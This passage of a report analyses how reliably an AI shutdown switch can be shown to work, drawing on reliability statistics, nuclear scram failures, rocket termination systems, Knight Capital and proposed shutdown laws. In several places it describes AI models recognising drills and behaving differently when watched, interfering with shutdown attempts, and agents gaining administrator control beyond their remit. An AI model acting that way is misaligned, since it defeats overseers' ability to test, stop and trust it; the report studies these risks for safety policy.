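Suppose that hidden faults arise at random at a rate of λ (lambda) a year, and that a proof test every T years finds and repairs all of them. Immediately after a test, the probability that the switch is broken is zero. After t years it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The probability therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero to λT, and then drops back to zero at the next test. Its average is half the maximum:

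average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes this formula from IEC 61508 and notes that it assumes repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests.

If a switch develops one hidden fault every ten years on average, λ is 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the average failure probability is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, so the switch would fail in about one emergency in 20. With monthly tests, T is 1/12 and the probability falls to about 0.004, or one emergency in 240. Faults arise just as often, but each one goes undetected for about two weeks on average instead of six months.

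Engineers developed this method mainly for equipment that wears out or breaks at random. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508's numerical targets concern such random failures, and that the standard treats software failures differently because they come from design mistakes. An AI kill switch is mostly software, which doesn't wear out, but it can still fail when a certificate expires, an administrator removes a permission it needs, or a team opens a new data centre and forgets to connect it. Like a stuck valve, these faults appear at unpredictable times and stay hidden, so λT/2 is a reasonable first estimate for them. The estimate doesn't cover a mistake that was in the switch from the start and that the proof test can't detect.

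The formula also assumes that emergencies are rare compared with tests. HSE says proof tests should reveal dangerous faults before a real demand does, and gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. OpenAI's staff had to cut off misbehaving agents twice in July 2026. At only two such occasions a year, yearly tests would give a product of two, and a fault would often go undiscovered until an emergency. Monthly tests would give 0.17, which is closer to meeting the rule.

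Frequent partial tests can't make up for infrequent full tests. In HSE's example, which uses invented figures, an emergency valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant can test it fully only once every four years. Its average failure probability is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. Operators add a partial test every three months, which moves the valve without closing it completely and detects faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016. The failure probability falls to 0.015. Even if they ran the partial test every hour, it would not fall below 0.014, because the remaining faults could still go undetected for up to four years.

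AI companies will probably face the same choice, since component tests are cheap and full drills are expensive. Suppose an automatic weekly test can detect 60% of the faults in the switch that has one fault every ten years. The rest involve people or partner companies and come to light only in a yearly drill. The average failure probability is then about 0.021, of which 0.020 comes from the faults that only the drill can find. More frequent automatic tests would barely reduce this figure, whereas a second drill each year would nearly halve it.

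### Why a second switch helps less than expected

If one switch fails in 5% of emergencies, an obvious remedy is to add a second, so that the system stops if either works. An AI company might have one switch that tells the servers to stop running the model and another that cuts their network connections. If the two failed independently and were tested yearly, both would fail in about 0.3% of emergencies.

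But some faults affect both. The two channels may use the same login service, the same list of copies or the same tired engineer. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and use β (beta) for the fraction of faults that disable both channels at once. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from the industrial controls company, gives a simplified formula. When the proof test finds every fault, it reduces to

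(1 − β)²λ²T²/3 + βλT/2

The first term covers separate faults that happen to disable both channels during the same interval. The second covers single faults that disable both channels, and it is the one-channel formula applied to those shared faults. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the fuller version of the standard's formula, which produces the same result if repairs take no time and the system detects no faults by itself.

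With λ = 0.1, yearly tests and β = 10%, the first term is 0.0027 and the second is 0.005. The total is about 0.008, compared with 0.05 for one channel. The second switch is clearly worth having, but shared faults now cause about two-thirds of the failures, although they make up only a tenth of the faults in each channel. If the company tests monthly, the total falls to about 0.0004, with 96% of it due to shared faults. A third switch connected to the same login service would then add almost no benefit, but a separate login would help a lot.

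The result depends heavily on β, and 10% is only an assumption. With yearly tests, the failure probability would be about 0.004 if β were 2%, and 0.026 if it were 50%. A company whose shutdown channels all start from the same list of running copies could be near the upper end of this range, because no channel would shut down a copy missing from the list.

Testing is a poor way to show that two pieces of software fail independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, the input is more likely to be difficult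 and the next version may fail too. An emergency that overloads a company's network may be a difficult input for every shutdown channel that uses the network.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also calculate how long such a link could go undetected. If each version fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ an hour and two versions fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently. An engineer could still run both versions for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

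Bishop and Povyakalo therefore calculate what component tests prove without assuming that the components fail independently. When either of two switches is enough to stop the system, their method adds the two switches' tests together. If each has passed 150 tests, the pair counts as having passed 300, which is enough to claim a failure probability of 1% at 95% confidence. Someone who assumed independence would multiply two failure probabilities of 2% and claim 0.04%, which is 25 times lower, from the same tests. When every step has to work, as in a shutdown that runs from alarm to confirmation, the method counts only the tests of the least-tested step. By this calculation, a company that has tested its stop command 3,000 times and its night-time call-out procedure twice has only two tests' worth of evidence for the whole shutdown.

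### How far testing can go with software

Proof tests catch a switch that has broken since the last test. They are less useful against a design mistake, because a test that misses it once will probably miss it every time. Software failures come mostly from design mistakes. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, examined how far testing can rule out such mistakes in software with extreme requirements, such as software for aircraft equipment that must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours.

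Littlewood and Strigini show that a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again, if the tester knows nothing else about it. To get even odds on a billion hours without failure, the tester must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure. Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes.

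Butler and Finelli estimate that engineers would have to run one copy of a system for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 itself describes extremely high reliability as hard to demonstrate by testing.

A kill switch is easier to test than flight software. It doesn't need to work billions of times in a row, and a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 1,000 might be acceptable if other safeguards exist. It also acts rarely, whereas flight software handles many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and testers needed a tenth of a second for each, the test that takes a million years for flight software would take 16 days. They regard this as mostly theoretical, because slow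 systems usually need more time for each test. A shutdown drill takes longer than a tenth of a second. If each took an hour, 299 drills run back to back would take 12 days, and 2,995 would take about four months. A company could do this on a replica, but could hardly do it on a service that people are using.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but observed that as the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the equipment that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, and they contrasted nuclear protection software,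 which can in principle be a few lines of code, with the enormous connected systems that control air traffic.

Keeping a kill switch small makes it easier to test. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety functions into separate, simple subsystems and making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls, because engineers can evaluate a simple part more convincingly. A command that disconnects a group of servers from the network is much easier to test thoroughly than an AI system that decides when another AI system should stop.

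### Why AI strains these assumptions

AI developers often release new models, adjust old ones, rewrite the software that distributes requests and rent computers from new suppliers. Strictly speaking, the count of successful drills restarts after each change that could affect the shutdown. A company that makes such a change every week and holds a drill every month never tests the same system twice, so it can't accumulate even the 29 successes needed to claim 90% reliability.

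The old drills are still some evidence about the company. If 12 successive versions have each passed a drill, its engineers seem to be good at keeping the switch working. Littlewood and Strigini apply their (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula to judging a new product by others made by the same process. After 12 passes, it gives a 93% chance that the next version will pass too. But they warn that the new product has to resemble the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Twelve versions of a chatbot would be weak evidence about the company's first agent that can rent its own servers.

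Frequent changes probably also raise the rate of hidden faults. If changes broke the switch once a year on average, instead of once in ten years, monthly tests would leave a failure probability of about 0.04, ten times as high as before. To get back to 0.004, the company would have to test the switch every three or four days. It would make more sense to run the automatic tests after every change and repeat the full drill after any change that affects who can stop the system or where it runs.

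Unlike a valve, an AI model may recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If the model then behaves differently, the drill does not represent a real demand, however many times the company repeats it.

A model that recognises drills can greatly reduce how much a test proves. Suppose a model recognises 90% of drills and always stops as instructed when it does. Only the other 10% provide evidence about what it would do in a real emergency. Out of 299 successful drills, about 30 would count, so the company could claim only 90% reliability, not the 99% it thought it had shown. The testers may not know which 30 drills went unrecognised, or that the share was only 10%. If the model recognised every drill, the results would show only how it behaves in drills.

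In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Such experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in an ordinary product. They do undermine the assumption, in the methods above, that a part such as a valve may stick but won't react to an attempt to close it. If a switch depends on the model's cooperation, its probability of failure could vary with the model's task, instructions and tools, and a single average would hide this variation.

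One reply is that it doesn't matter whether a model recognises the drill if the company puts the switch outside the model's reach. Engineers could cut power or network access to the model's servers, or cancel its credentials from a separate system. They can test such a switch without the real model by loading a harmless program onto the same servers and shutting it down hundreds of times, with different staff and different parts of the system broken. For this part of the shutdown, the ordinary statistics apply about as well as they do to other safety equipment.

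This is probably the best available approach, but it leaves several things untested. The tests rely on the switch being out of the model's reach, and in July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's own infrastructure. Security specialists can look for ways into the switch, but a limited number of failed attempts doesn't prove that there are none, and the next model may be better at finding one than they are. The tests also begin with an order to stop. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises that someone is monitoring it, it may never trigger an alarm, and then nobody will give the order. And a harmless program doesn't copy itself, collect passwords or start jobs on another company's computers, so shutting it down repeatedly doesn't show whether responders could find what a real agent had left behind.

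## Shutdown tests in reactors, rocket launches and trading

Regulators already require nuclear operators, rocket companies and stockbrokers to be able to stop what they are running. In all three industries, a safeguard has failed or worked too slowly in real use, and investigators have published what went wrong. Their findings show which faults ordinary tests tend to miss.

### How operators stop a reactor

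Operators stop a nuclear reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Inserting all of them quickly is called a scram or a trip. Sensors measure quantities such as water level and pressure, and if one crosses a limit, the reactor protection system trips the reactor automatically. Operators can also trip it from the control room.

In General Electric's boiling-water reactors, water pressure drives the control rods into the core. In Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors, an electric current holds the rods out of the core, and they fall in when it stops. The current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one drops the rods.

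Operators test most of a reactor's shutdown system in pieces, because testing it all at once shuts down the plant. They might open one breaker while a bypass breaker keeps the reactor running, or check a sensor without moving any control rods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worries most about an "anticipated transient without scram", in which an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of cooling water, requires an emergency shutdown (a scram) but the control rods don't go in.

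### Browns Ferry 3, 1980

On 28 June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were shutting down Unit 3 to repair its water supply. At about a third of full power, they began a routine manual scram, which normally inserts all the control rods in a few seconds. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 rods failed to go fully in, all of them on the east side of the core. After a second attempt, 59 were still partly out, and after a third, 47 were. The fourth attempt, about 14 minutes after the first, fully inserted the remaining rods.

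Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, traced the failure to water already in the large pipes that serve the east half of the core. These pipes must be nearly empty before the rods move in, because each rod's drive pushes about 0.75 gallons of water into them. Lanik estimated that they had about 40 gallons of free space, when the rods on that side needed roughly 70 even without leaks. The rods moved until the pipes filled and the pressure stopped them. Each time the operators drained some water and tried again, the rods moved a little further.

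As a safeguard against this, four float switches in a tank were supposed to trigger a scram when the tank held 50 gallons, while the pipes still had room. But the tank stood on the west side of the reactor, and water from the east pipes reached it through about 150 feet of narrow pipe with a total drop of less than two feet. The tank could drain faster than it filled, so the east pipes could fill up while the tank stayed almost empty, even if nothing was blocked.

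A technician who filled the tank to test the switches would have seen them work every time. Testing the switches alone could not reveal the mistaken assumption that the level in the tank reflected the level in the pipes. Lanik never established why the water had collected. The most likely cause was a blockage, which the first scram may have flushed out or the inspectors may have removed by accident. The plant also had no written procedure for a scram that only partly worked.

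Five days after the failure, the NRC told operators of similar reactors that were running to check their pipes for water within three days. Within 20 days, they also had to do one manual and one automatic scram with more than half of the rods withdrawn, and time the rods and valves. Results from these tests at another plant, Dresden 3, and from further tests at Browns Ferry 1 soon showed how much the drainage depended on proper venting, and the NRC then required a vent that was always open.

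Analysis on paper revealed another fault that the tests had missed. If the plant's compressed air supply weakened, valves could drift slightly open and let up to 370 gallons a minute into the pipes without noticeably moving the rods. Operators would then have had only a few minutes to scram the reactor before they no longer could. In January 1981 the NRC ordered plants to install an automatic scram for low air pressure. For the permanent repair, its engineers recommended putting the tank directly under the pipes, with a short, wide connection, and using more than one kind of level sensor.

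### Salem 1, 1983

The Salem plant in New Jersey has two Westinghouse reactors. Each of its trip breakers had two devices that could open it: an undervoltage device, which acted when it lost power, and a shunt coil, which acted when it received power. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, while an operator's manual signal went to both. The table mostly follows *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's review of whether the reactor could safely restart.

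| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 1982 | One breaker at Salem 2 fails in a routine test. |
| 6 January 1983 | One breaker at Salem 2 fails during a real trip. The other opens. |
| January 1983 | Staff clean, lubricate and adjust the undervoltage devices at Salem 1. |
| 20 February | Both breakers at Salem 1 work during a trip. |
| 22 February | Both fail. An operator trips the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, and nobody notices the failure. |
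| 25 February | Both fail again. Operators trip the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later. |
| 26 February | After questions from the NRC, the company rereads its computer records and discovers the failure of 22 February. |

The manual trip on 22 February protected the plant but also hid the fault, so the company restarted a reactor whose automatic trip didn't work. Its records contained the evidence, but it examined them closely only after the second failure. An AI company could make the same mistake if an engineer stopped an agent by hand and nobody checked whether the automatic stop had already failed.

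Before the failures, the company tested one breaker a month through its undervoltage device, so it tested each breaker every two months. It opened the breakers with the shunt coil more often. Those openings confirmed that a breaker could move but did not test the undervoltage device, on which an automatic trip depended. NRC staff judged the programme ineffective.

They attributed the failures mainly to wear, which poor lubrication and maintenance had accelerated. Westinghouse had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974, after a breaker stuck at another plant, but Salem had never done preventive maintenance on these breakers. The breakers were missing from the plant's master list of equipment. The orders for the January work described it as unrelated to safety, so no quality inspector had to review it.

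Operators also had trouble with the manual trip. On 22 February an operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back before he could use the switch. On 25 February the operators took about 30 minutes to realise that the automatic system had failed, and the staff on duty could not say whether a red light indicated a trip signal or a completed trip. Dircks also reported that the control room had more than 12 different alarm sounds, when the recommended maximum was nine, and that at least ten indicators on one panel seemed to have burned-out bulbs.

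The plant was lucky that the reactor was at low power both times, 20% on the first occasion and 12% on the second, according to the NRC. At higher power, the operators might have had much less time to act. *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), an NRC review, reports that if nobody acts, the pressure passes an acceptable limit in about 100 seconds in a Westinghouse reactor and in 47 seconds in one rival design.

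The company proposed to test the undervoltage devices every 31 days, and NRC staff had to decide whether that was often enough. Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, started from a target of three failures in 100,000 demands and calculated the interval in two ways:

- If the breakers failed independently, the average probability that both were broken would be λ²T²/3, the formula for two channels without shared faults. Records listed 21 failures of single breakers in 220 reactor-years, or about 0.095 a year. To meet the target, T had to be about 35 days.
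- If the pair counted as one system, the formula was λT/2. That system had failed once in 250 reactor-years, or 0.004 times a year, and T had to be about 6 days.

Assuming independence made the acceptable interval six times as long. Houston counted the two February failures as one event. Counting them separately would have cut the second answer to about three days. He warned that both models might be "grossly oversimplified", and he supported monthly tests partly on engineering judgement.

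Houston also thought testing too often could do harm. While one breaker was under test, the other and the bypass breaker both took their signals from the same set of electronics, so a single fault there could have blocked an automatic trip. Staff might also forget to return the equipment to its normal setup afterwards. He therefore advised against the company's plan to test the shunt coil every week. NRC staff were also concerned about wear, since repeated operation may have helped damage the original devices.

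Before the restart, the manufacturer tested the new undervoltage devices 25 times and the plant tested them ten more times, without a failure. By the sample-size formula, 35 successes support a reliability of only 92% at 95% confidence, and demonstrating the target reliability would have needed about 100,000 successes. The decision to restart therefore depended heavily on other evidence, such as the new parts, a proper maintenance schedule and retraining. The plant also agreed to test the undervoltage device, the shunt coil and the manual switches separately before each start-up. Its new procedure told operators to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the instruments showed an automatic trip was due, without first assessing the state of the whole plant.

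### The rule that followed

In 1984 the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, which requires backup equipment of a different design. Every boiling-water reactor needs a second system for inserting the rods, independent of the first from the sensors to the final valves. It also needs pumps that can inject a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons, and, to reduce power, an automatic way to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core. Every pressurised-water reactor needs separate equipment to start its emergency water supply and stop the turbine.

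Among pressurised-water reactors, only those from two makers must also have a second scram system. Westinghouse reactors do not need one, and they generally tolerate a failed trip better because their valves can release more pressure. The rule therefore did not require a second system at Salem, even though events there helped prompt it.

An NRC task force had proposed a second scram system for Westinghouse reactors as well. According to NRC minutes of a meeting on the task force's work, W. Kerr objected, asking how this would solve a problem that came from poor maintenance and poor management. His objection was reasonable, because a company that neglects one system may neglect two. But a second system with a different mechanism would still have helped when the latches stuck, if someone had maintained it.

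The NRC's 2003 review concluded that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. No reactor protection system had failed completely since 1984. Much of the improvement came from reactors needing the system less often. Automatic trips fell from about four per reactor each year in 1983 to 0.5 after 1997, which alone cut the expected frequency of a failed trip almost tenfold.

Fewer trips also provide less evidence about whether the system works. The review's estimates of the probability of failure on demand ranged from about 2 to 57 in a million, and the NRC expected that narrowing this range would take many more years of reactor operation.

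### Destroying a rocket in flight

Rockets carry a flight termination system, which ends the powered flight of a rocket that goes off course before it can endanger people on the ground. US launch rules require the system to break open solid-fuel motors or otherwise leave them without useful thrust, and to disperse liquid fuel. It must do this without detonating the fuel. Either a safety officer on the ground sends the command or, in an autonomous system, an onboard computer triggers the shutdown based on the rocket's position and speed.

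The Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules (FAA, 2011) require an analysis showing that a rocket's flight termination system has a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, a company would need 2,995 successful terminations in a row, each of which would destroy a rocket.

Companies therefore assess the system's reliability by testing and analysing its parts. They test sample components under harsher vibration, heat and shock than they expect in flight, and check each unit that will fly. Because an explosive charge works only once, they fire a sample from each batch, and before launch they check the command path without setting off the charges. They then combine the components' reliabilities in a statistical model. They must also look for single faults that could disable the whole system and for "sneak circuits", which are unintended electrical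 paths that could block a command or send a false one.

The resulting 0.999 is a prediction, and its accuracy depends on whether the model includes every important way to fail and whether the tests resemble a real flight. This approach is reasonable for a mechanism that nobody can test thousands of times, but the number is weaker evidence than the same number from 2,995 real successes.

The first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed a limit of the method. The rocket lost engines and began to tumble, and its autonomous system fired the destruct charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. The command and the charges had both worked, so tests of those components could all have passed. The error was in the assumption about how quickly this much damage would destroy a rocket of this size and design.

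When the FAA closed its investigation in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. SpaceX said it had improved the system and requalified it.

The FAA requires different levels of reliability for different launches. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) invited comments on planned guidance for "reduced reliability" flight safety systems. A regulator could likewise require stronger evidence for an agent that controls outside equipment than for a chatbot that can only answer questions.

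### Knight Capital and the rules for trading

An automated trading system resembles a deployed AI system more closely than a reactor or rocket does. It is software that its owner changes often, and it acts on other companies' systems faster than people can follow.

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The rule requires automatic checks that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. Brokers must keep these checks under their direct control and review them every year, and their chief executives must certify them. The rule doesn't require a kill switch by name.

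It was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the company, Knight had begun installing new code on eight servers a few days before the failure, and a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed.

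Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not test afterwards whether Power Peg still worked. When customers' orders reached the eighth server in 2012, Power Peg started up and kept trading because it could no longer detect that the orders were complete.

The software turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

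An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the company had no adequate procedure for the emergency, so its engineers tried to find the fault while the software kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

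The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, and had given too little attention to what could happen if the order software malfunctioned. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to any automatic control that could stop orders. It also did not have a second technician check the installation. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule.

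A simple end-to-end drill, in which staff had to cut off a malfunctioning server without knowing the cause, might have exposed the missing procedure. It would probably not have found the old code on the eighth server. To find that, Knight needed to compare the software installed on every server.

The European Union's rules are more explicit about stopping trading. Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has applied to firms that use algorithmic trading since January 2018. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can also stop only part of its trading. Compliance staff must be able to contact the people with access to the kill function at all times. The firm's real-time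 monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

Every year the firm must assess its own systems and write a validation report. The assessment includes testing whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A runaway algorithm may itself overload the system that is supposed to cancel its orders, and a test under light traffic would miss this fault. But the firm chooses much of the method and judges its own results, and Knight's annual reviews show that a company can examine its controls without asking the right question.

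### What is different about AI

Reactor operators know a trip has succeeded when all the rods are in and the chain reaction has stopped, though the plant must still remove the remaining heat. At Browns Ferry, operators could see that 76 rods had not gone in and try again. The reactor also stays in one building. An AI company has neither a clear sign that a shutdown has worked nor a system that stays in one place, as OpenAI's long search for running copies in July showed.

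Houston could also base his test intervals on breaker failures from many nuclear plants with similar equipment, and most of those failures had harmed nobody. AI regulators could collect comparable data by requiring developers to report every failed stop, including those in drills. But shutdown systems that differ from company to company and change every few weeks would be harder to compare than Westinghouse breakers.

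Trading is closer to AI in the problems that remain after a shutdown. Cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse trades already made. If Knight had used a kill switch after 45 minutes, it would still have had billions of dollars in unwanted positions, and selling them too quickly could have moved prices against it. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have a plan for outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. A comparable rule for AI agents would require developers to plan and rehearse how staff deal with whatever a stopped agent leaves behind.

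## Who may order a shutdown

After the failures at Salem, operators had a clear instruction to trip the reactor by hand as soon as the instruments showed that a trip was due. US law has no comparable rule for AI. Even if a company can stop a model within minutes, that doesn't settle who may order a shutdown, what evidence they need, how the company can appeal, or who pays if the order was a mistake.

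The government has already caused one shutdown. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, the company turned them off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the government can do a great deal to control frontier AI on national-security grounds, but that no consistent body of law governs when it should act or what standard it should apply.

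### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers only large commercial services, with thresholds of $100 million in computing power and $500 million in yearly revenue from the system. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The bill can also cover a company whose product is built on somebody else's model, although that company could switch off only its own product.

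Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems in whole or in part. It would have to consider a graduated response and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill defines this as any of the following, if it happens outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

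- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

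The secretary could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could go as far as a full shutdown.

Under the bill's text, the secretary can use this power only after an incident has occurred. This is narrower than the sponsors' description of the power. According to Ted Lieu's office, the secretary could act against a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The secretary probably couldn't have used the bill against Fable in June if, as Anthropic understood, the government was concerned about a method of getting around the model's safeguards.

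The July attack on Hugging Face is also a hard case, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test. The government could argue that the agents left structured testing when they entered another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation), tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

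The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't decide within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order, and it doesn't require the secretary to show the company the evidence.

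Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company at the $500 million threshold, 25 days of defiance could cost a year's revenue from the technology. But a company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose over $20 million a day in sales during a full shutdown, so paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

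The bill requires companies to be able to shut down their systems and provides for compliance checks after a shutdown order, but it doesn't require routine tests. CISA's voluntary shutdown standards might recommend tests, but they aren't due until 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules. CISA could perhaps require tests in the binding rules, since maintaining a switch would seem to include testing it, but the bill doesn't oblige CISA to do so.

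A grace period makes the omission more serious. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a company that tests its switch every week, but a company that never tests may not discover the defect until the switch fails in an emergency, and the 30 days would start only then.

### Leaving the decision to the company

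Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer, not the government, decide when to use it, Anews reported. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, so the Senate did not vote on the bill itself.

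Developers know their own systems best, and they can act without first persuading a government department. But they lose money during a shutdown and may be reluctant to believe a warning. In June, OpenAI's staff could have stopped a suspicious test but let it continue. A legal duty to install a switch would have made no difference. Kennedy's case for the bill, as Anews reported it, didn't include a duty to test the switch.

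### The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so it could apply to an unreleased research model like the one at OpenAI. It applies regardless of the developer's revenue.

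The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The $1 billion damage threshold is ten times the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but the secretary could act before any harm occurred.

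In an emergency, the secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, which the secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

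A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Final orders would be public, except for sensitive details.

No court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose its main product for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without a judge examining the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would let a company go to court at once, but an order under that Act could last indefinitely if the company lost. A better law would probably combine early court review with an expiry date for orders.

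The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder to avoid an order by changing the model. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions and new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule is meant to prevent improvised orders, though an administration could still try to justify one on other grounds. The rule could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that the Secretary of Homeland Security had no authority to order a shutdown in response to such a risk.

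The emergency provisions depend on the developer being able to carry out an order, but they don't require it to build or test a shutdown mechanism. Elsewhere, the bill requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their response to serious incidents, and to pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. An auditor might check shutdown drills if the developer had committed to them in its framework. The bill would also license outside organisations to assess the largest developers.

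### The British clause and California's proposal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding shutdown powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI, a campaign group, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with him on the text, known as new clause 12. Eleven other MPs had signed it by 3 June 2026, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, according to UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026).

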